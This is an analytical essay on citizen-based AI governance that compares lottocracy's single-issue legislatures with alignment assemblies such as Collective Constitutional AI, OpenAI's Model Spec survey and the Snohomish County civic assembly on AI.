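Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than two-thirds. In a larger group, each company needs more trust in each rival. If there are five companies and one defector is enough to spoil the hunt, a company that holds back needs all four others to do the same. Even if each has a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That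 is just under two-thirds, so a company could think each rival very likely to cooperate and still decide to race.

The parties in a stag hunt therefore need assurance that the others will cooperate, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. The independent evaluators could provide the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to serve as the trusted witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

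Guerrero's argument about capture gives some support to this idea, because nobody can choose the members of a fairly drawn assembly, unlike those of a panel of eminent scientists, who have to be appointed. The assembly's members could not inspect a model themselves, but they could question the evaluators in public and judge how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

It is less clear that the US and Chinese governments would believe them. A lottery in proportion to population would give China about 17% of the seats and the United States about 4%. Each government might also suspect the other of pressuring its own citizens in the assembly or influencing whoever ran the lottery. An assembly could vouch only for what evaluators had seen, which would exclude any secret projects a government kept them out of.

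A deeper problem is that the race may be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. If the value of racing while the rival holds back rises from 3 to 5, the company does better by racing in either case, so assurance that the rival will hold back does not help. President Trump seems to see the race with China in this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is not conclusive, since a president who would accept a joint slowdown but expected China to cheat might say the same thing in public.

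Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead is worth little if it ends in a disaster that ruins the leader too. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a lead is worth 5 without a disaster and 0 with one, and a shared slowdown is worth 4. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% would value the lead at 4.5 and prefer it to the slowdown, while one that puts the chance at 30% would value the lead at only 3.5 and prefer the slowdown. So an assembly might have to convince governments of the danger before it could reassure them about one another. Public opinion has not been enough so far. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the administration still rejected a slowdown.

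### Plans closer to a working institution

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper around a series of events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The plan is a modest way to get public views into negotiations between governments, and it does not depend on either superpower agreeing to slow down.

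Other writers would give citizens more power. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies, chosen by lottery, that could set binding goals and constraints for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a nationally representative council of 100 people who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions" (sets of written principles for an AI model to follow) from a pool supplied by AI companies and others. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne divides policy on advanced AI among parallel juries and adds a meta-jury to resolve conflicts between them.

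| Proposal | What it shares with a SILL | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore and colleagues, 2023 | Lottery, one subject, informed deliberation | Writes a bill of rights to guide AI's development, not law |
| Landemore, August 2026 | One subject, with a lottery in the last stage | Starts with self-selected chatbot users, and no court can enforce the result |
| Landemore and Tang, September 2026 | Lottery, one subject | Stands outside every state, so cannot make national law |
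| Citizens' Track on AI | One subject, informed deliberation | Feeds public views into talks between governments |
| One Project | Lottery, expert briefing, binding decisions | Sets goals and constraints and leaves others to carry them out |
| Tech Policy Press | One subject, fixed terms, a learning phase | Chooses among texts that other people wrote |
| Vergne | Lottery, narrow subjects, a coordinating body | Uses juries in place of standing legislatures |

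All of these bodies would work alongside or under elected governments. Guerrero expects elections to undermine any institution in that position. On his view, a government that has already rejected a slowdown would ignore an assembly that recommended one.

### An illustration: the AI SILL considers a testing rule

A hypothetical example, which neither Guerrero nor anyone above has proposed, shows the problems his design would face. Suppose the United States is a lottocracy and one of its legislatures is an AI SILL with 450 members. A citizens' group submits a rule that no company may release a frontier model until an outside body has tested it, and the SILL puts the rule on its agenda.

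The rule may apply too late. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that in the summer of 2026 badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed all of these incidents. A company that wanted light regulation might support the rule for that reason. The SILL could correct this because its committees can write competing drafts. One draft might cover release, and another might require an outside check before a company runs risky experiments on an unreleased model.

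The members will see the need for a second draft only if someone explains it during the learning phase. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, used to work for them or own shares in them. Choosing experts at random, as Guerrero proposes, would not correct for this. If 70% of the qualified experts had ties to the industry, a randomly chosen panel of ten would have an industry majority about 85% of the time. Under his disclosure rule, the members would learn about these ties but would still have no other experts to consult.

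The simplest fix is to reserve half of the places for experts without such ties, which should become easier as outside evaluators gain experience inside the companies. Ties to a company also don't guarantee loyalty to its interests, as the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed. Getting the facts is harder than finding experts, because the companies hold the records of their own failed experiments. A SILL could pass a law requiring companies to hand over those records, which no advisory assembly could do. Congress could pass the same law, but its members' need for campaign money might make them reluctant to.

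In the consultation phase, members would hear from a public that already tends to want AI to slow down. Polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals (Frazier 2026, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*), so members could ask what delay or cost people would accept in return for testing. AI makes this phase less reliable because a company or campaign group could generate thousands of plausible comments from people who do not exist, though town-hall meetings are much harder to fake.

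If the process takes a year and companies replace their leading models every four months, the members will vote on models three generations newer than the ones they first studied. A law that named particular tests or danger levels could be out of date before it took effect.

The SILL could avoid this by deciding the things that change slowly, such as which harms the tests must look for, who may carry them out and how much risk is too much. It could leave the technical details to an agency that can revise them every month. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends a similar division of labour. An assembly can set limits before an emergency, so that officials know how far they may go when they have to act quickly, and it can review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. A SILL suits this role better than a temporary assembly because it would still exist at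 the time of the review. The drawback is that companies would turn their attention to the agency, and the SILL's members would come to depend on the agency's permanent officials, as Landa and Pevnick warned.

### One technology and twenty legislatures

The AI SILL's subject would also overlap with those of most of the other nineteen. The defence SILL might want new military models without delay, the labour SILL might want to limit how employers use AI, and the energy SILL would decide whether data centres could get enough electricity. In his 2021 paper, Guerrero names three worries about single-issue bodies that apply here. Policies in different areas can conflict at the same time (synchronic incoherence), policies can change erratically from year to year (diachronic incoherence), and there may be no good way to divide policy into separate issues. The third worry is especially serious for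 AI, since software that picks targets for a drone belongs equally to AI and to defence.

Guerrero concedes that the worries are serious but thinks institutional design can plausibly deal with them. He points out that existing governments already divide their work by subject, among administrative agencies and legislative subcommittees. A dispute between people who regulate AI and people who buy weapons would therefore arise under any system. But Congress as a whole can settle such a dispute with a vote, while a lottocracy has no general legislature that could do so.

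Two of Guerrero's devices could settle disputes between single-issue, lottery-selected legislatures (SILLs). The first is to require another SILL's consent. The AI SILL could write the testing rule, but the defence SILL would have to agree to any part that covered military models. This would work well for two bodies. If the labour and energy SILLs also had to consent, any of the four could block the rule, and the system would start to produce the gridlock that single-issue bodies are supposed to prevent. The second is to let a structural assembly decide, which would avoid the vetoes but require its members to master several subjects at once. The best arrangement is probably to give the AI SILL only what all frontier models have in common, such as testing, and leave particular uses of AI to the bodies that already deal with each field. The structural assembly would then have fewer disputes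 to settle.

The consistency of a SILL's decisions over time depends partly on luck. Suppose that 55% of Americans would support the testing rule if they had studied it. If the 450 members are treated as independent draws, a SILL would have only about a 2% chance of lacking a majority for the rule. If the figure were 52%, the chance would be about one in five, and a rule that passed in one decade could fall in the next although the public had not changed its mind. Replacing only a third of the members each year slows such swings, and requiring a larger majority to repeal a recent law would make them rarer. Elections share this weakness, since a small change in the vote can reverse policy, but a company deciding whether to build a testing laboratory would still want to know that the rule would last.

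None of these devices fully reaches developers in other countries. The SILL could apply its rule to every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever the developer was based, and most foreign companies would probably comply to keep their American customers. But the rule would not stop a company with no American customers, would do little about a model that anyone could download from a foreign website, and could not prevent a dangerous experiment in a laboratory abroad.

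Any national legislature, elected or not, has the same limits, which is why Landemore and Tang want a global body. In principle, a global assembly could say which restrictions on AI people in many countries would accept, and a SILL or an ordinary parliament could turn them into law. For this to work, China would have to adopt the restrictions and let somebody check that it was following them, but it would not have to adopt lotteries.

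## How do alignment assemblies differ from lottocracy, and what have they achieved?

Alignment assemblies ask members of the public how AI should behave, or how governments and companies should manage it, and pass the answers to someone with the power to act on them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, launched the first ones in February 2023, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*. The founders, whose team included Audrey Tang, argued in the project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that a few competing firms could not set a public vision for AI and that policy moved too slowly to fill the gap.

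Guerrero wants to replace the people who hold power, whereas the project wanted to influence them. It thought that AI labs, their hardware and computing suppliers, their investors, and policymakers controlled the direction of AI, and it began with two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. It hoped for results in months, not decades.

In a typical assembly, the organisers agree on a question with their partner and recruit participants, usually online. The participants vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on, a format called a wikisurvey. The organisers then work out which statements have broad support and give the results to the partner, who decides what to do with them.

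The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots from 2023. The one with OpenAI produced a ranked list of the AI risks that most worried the US public, meant for use in testing models and deciding when to release them. Another, with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, asked how the government should respond to generative AI. It adapted vTaiwan, an online consultation that anyone interested can join, so its participants were volunteers. The project expected the results to feed into Taiwanese policy over the following year, but this does not show that they did.

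### A constitution from the public

The best-known pilot was Collective Constitutional AI, which the project ran with Anthropic. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the original list, and the experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote one.

The organisers recruited an online sample of about a thousand Americans to resemble the population. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. By the organisers' account, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, so a typical participant voted on only a few dozen statements. The researchers kept the statements with wide support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the resulting list as training instructions. For example,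 a statement that AI should avoid something became an instruction to choose whichever of two answers did less of it.

The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. These results are good evidence that a company can use principles from the public without making its model worse. They are weaker evidence that the public was in charge, since the researchers decided which statements to keep and how to word them.

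The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic used the full public constitution to train a research model, and used one clause from it in training a model that it released. That clause concerned respect for disability rights, which few people at Anthropic are likely to have opposed.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

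OpenAI's main exercise concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Spec or discuss it with one another.

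OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates how far the public endorses the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and therefore which parts of the Spec people would judge. It also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model that did the ranking, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

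OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the explanations people had given. The researcher noticed that people wanted the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, though a researcher could not read the responses of a million people.

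OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The survey changed a policy, though the company had warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. OpenAI never showed the final proposals to the participants, and it concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. There were sensible reasons for caution, since someone who prefers a persuasive political answer in one conversation has not considered what happens when a campaign asks for a million of them. OpenAI's participants had no opportunity to hear about that danger, and an assembly with time to do so might have reached a different view.

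Other developers have tried similar exercises. Ovadya and colleagues list Google DeepMind's STELA project and Meta's Community Forums, which are meant to be representative and which inform Meta's decisions about products and policies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment. None of these companies has promised to do what the public tells it.

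### Forty residents and a county council

Snohomish County, Washington, came closer to Guerrero's model in 2026 because it used a lottery and gave people time to learn. Reporters had found that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. Two county council members, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, suggested that a citizens' assembly consider how the county should use AI. The council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to try such an assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026).

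Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, organised the Snohomish County assembly with money from five foundations. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group of 40 at random from the people who replied. They also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of the 40 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, and the organisers provided childcare.

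The assembly met for three weekends in May and June. On the first, members questioned experts in technology, law and government and looked at the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. On the second, they acted out scenarios, such as reporting a heart attack to an automated phone system that did not treat the call as urgent, and began drafting recommendations. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was more reasonable. On the third weekend, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously.

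Of more than 50 proposals, 35 reached the required 80%. Members agreed unanimously on just one, that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution to the problem. Others would leave final decisions to people, give residents legal recourse if their data leaks, and require staff to disclose when AI has helped them answer an email. Members also proposed a permanent "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

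With 29 people voting, a proposal needed 24 votes to pass, a high threshold that partly made up for the small sample. If exactly half the county would have supported a proposal after the same three weekends, a random group of 29 would give it at least 24 votes only about once in 3,700 tries. The real chance was higher, because members influenced one another and had all volunteered. The threshold also made individual absences matter. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, rather than to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79% support. That matches 23 votes out of 29, one short, and 11 of the 40 people selected were not there to vote.

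The organisers decided what counted as relevant. Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, told reporters that facilitators had been dismissive when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to keep the discussion on its assigned question and on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators included them as an appendix. This is a milder version of the influence Pénigaud de Mourgues observed in France, and the members resisted it with some success.

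Members also heard from no county staff. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) quotes a county spokeswoman as saying that the executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had wanted them there, and several members complained that they were writing rules for people they could not question. The speakers included the head of the procurement company Civic Marketplace and a city councillor who also works for Dell. There is no sign that either steered the results, but an assembly with power over contracts would need stricter rules about such witnesses.

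Members presented their report to the council on 8 July. The council had agreed before the assembly began that it would respond to the report, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and The Herald expected the council to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work that month. Local coverage since then does not appear to report any of the 35 recommendations becoming law. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Mead predicted that the council would probably not adopt all of them, but said he would be disappointed if it filed them away.

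### How they compare with a SILL

The table compares three of these exercises with one of Guerrero's single-issue, lottery-selected legislatures (SILLs). Only Snohomish County used a lottery, and even there people first had to answer a letter.

| | SILL | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | 450 adults chosen by lot, who may decline | About 1,000 Americans in an online sample | About 1,000 recruited people in 19 countries | 40 residents drawn by lot from those who replied; 29 finished |
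| **Who sets the question** | Members, from outside proposals in their policy area | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | The council and the organisers |
| **Time to learn** | Part of a three-year term | No separate learning phase | No separate learning phase | Part of about 40 hours |
| **Does the result bind?** | Yes, as law | No | No | No, but the council agreed to respond |
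| **Does the body last?** | Yes, with a third of members replaced each year | No | No | No, though members proposed a permanent board |

The number of participants matters less than the table might suggest. OpenAI consulted more people than a SILL would contain, but it asked for their first reactions. The 29 people in Snohomish County had time to change their minds, and some did. One member who had hoped to stop the county from using AI came to see its value for translation. A software engineer who arrived wanting to promote AI ended up giving more weight to its social effects.

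### What it would take to transfer power

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to measure how much power an organisation has given away. Their Democracy Levels framework has six levels, which they illustrate with rules about how AI may persuade people:

- **Level 0:** The company or government writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1:** It asks the public for recommendations and uses them as it sees fit.
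- **Level 2:** The public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the organisation rejects or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The rules are binding, provided they are feasible and within the scope of the question.
- **Level 4:** Binding processes start automatically when some agreed event occurs, so the organisation cannot avoid one by never asking.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes happen, with checks on one another.

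They place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's survey and the Snohomish County assembly belong there too, since a council that has to respond can still refuse. A lottocracy would be at level 5, because SILLs would make law on subjects they choose and structural assemblies would oversee the procedure.

For OpenAI to reach level 2, participants would have to agree on specific wording for the Model Spec, and the company would have to publish in advance the grounds on which it could reject that wording. At level 3, OpenAI could no longer reject a rule merely because it disliked the rule. A public promise would not be enough, since a later board could withdraw it. Ovadya and colleagues say an organisation must be able to bind itself legally and technically, and must give the process the information it needs and build the results into its operations. A company might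 bind itself through its charter or through a contract with an independent body that could sue it.

Meta has already given away some power of this kind. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4. But the board was not designed to represent the public, and its advice on broader policy does not bind Meta, so the company still controls the general rules.

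Snohomish County could reach level 2 more easily. The council might agree to enact each recommendation unless a majority voted against it and gave reasons. The council would still vote recommendations into law, so it would not have to rewrite the county's constitution. Level 3 would be much harder, because elected councillors would have to give up a power the law assigns them.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to the decisions of a badly informed or unrepresentative group could do harm. They say the process must also withstand manipulation, and the public must know about it and accept it as legitimate. OpenAI's survey would be a poor basis for binding rules because its participants never considered the wider effects of their preferences.

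### Practice for power, or a substitute for it

Supporters see advisory assemblies as a first step. Ovadya and colleagues argue that organisations and the public need to build "democratic muscle", and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A council that has watched ordinary people handle one difficult subject may trust them with another, and organisers learn what goes wrong while mistakes still do little harm. Guerrero's advice to start with cities and counties rests on similar reasoning, although he wants the experiments to lead to bodies that make law.

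Critics can reply that an organisation has little reason to go beyond level 1 if it gets most of what it wants there. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes can cost less than complying with new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. The same incentive could lead a company to consult people for its reputation while keeping every important decision for itself. Some members in Snohomish County had a similar worry about their council. One of them, after seeing how many AI tools the county was already using, asked why the members were there at all.

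The record so far fits the critics' account better, because the documented changes are one clause in a model's training and some revisions to the Model Spec, and the companies were free to refuse all of them. The supporters could still be right, since the exercises are recent and a council can take more than a few months to pass a law. The proposed oversight board in Snohomish County will be a better test than the disclosure rules, because a permanent board could question systems that officials have already bought, while telling residents when they are talking to a machine is easy for the county.
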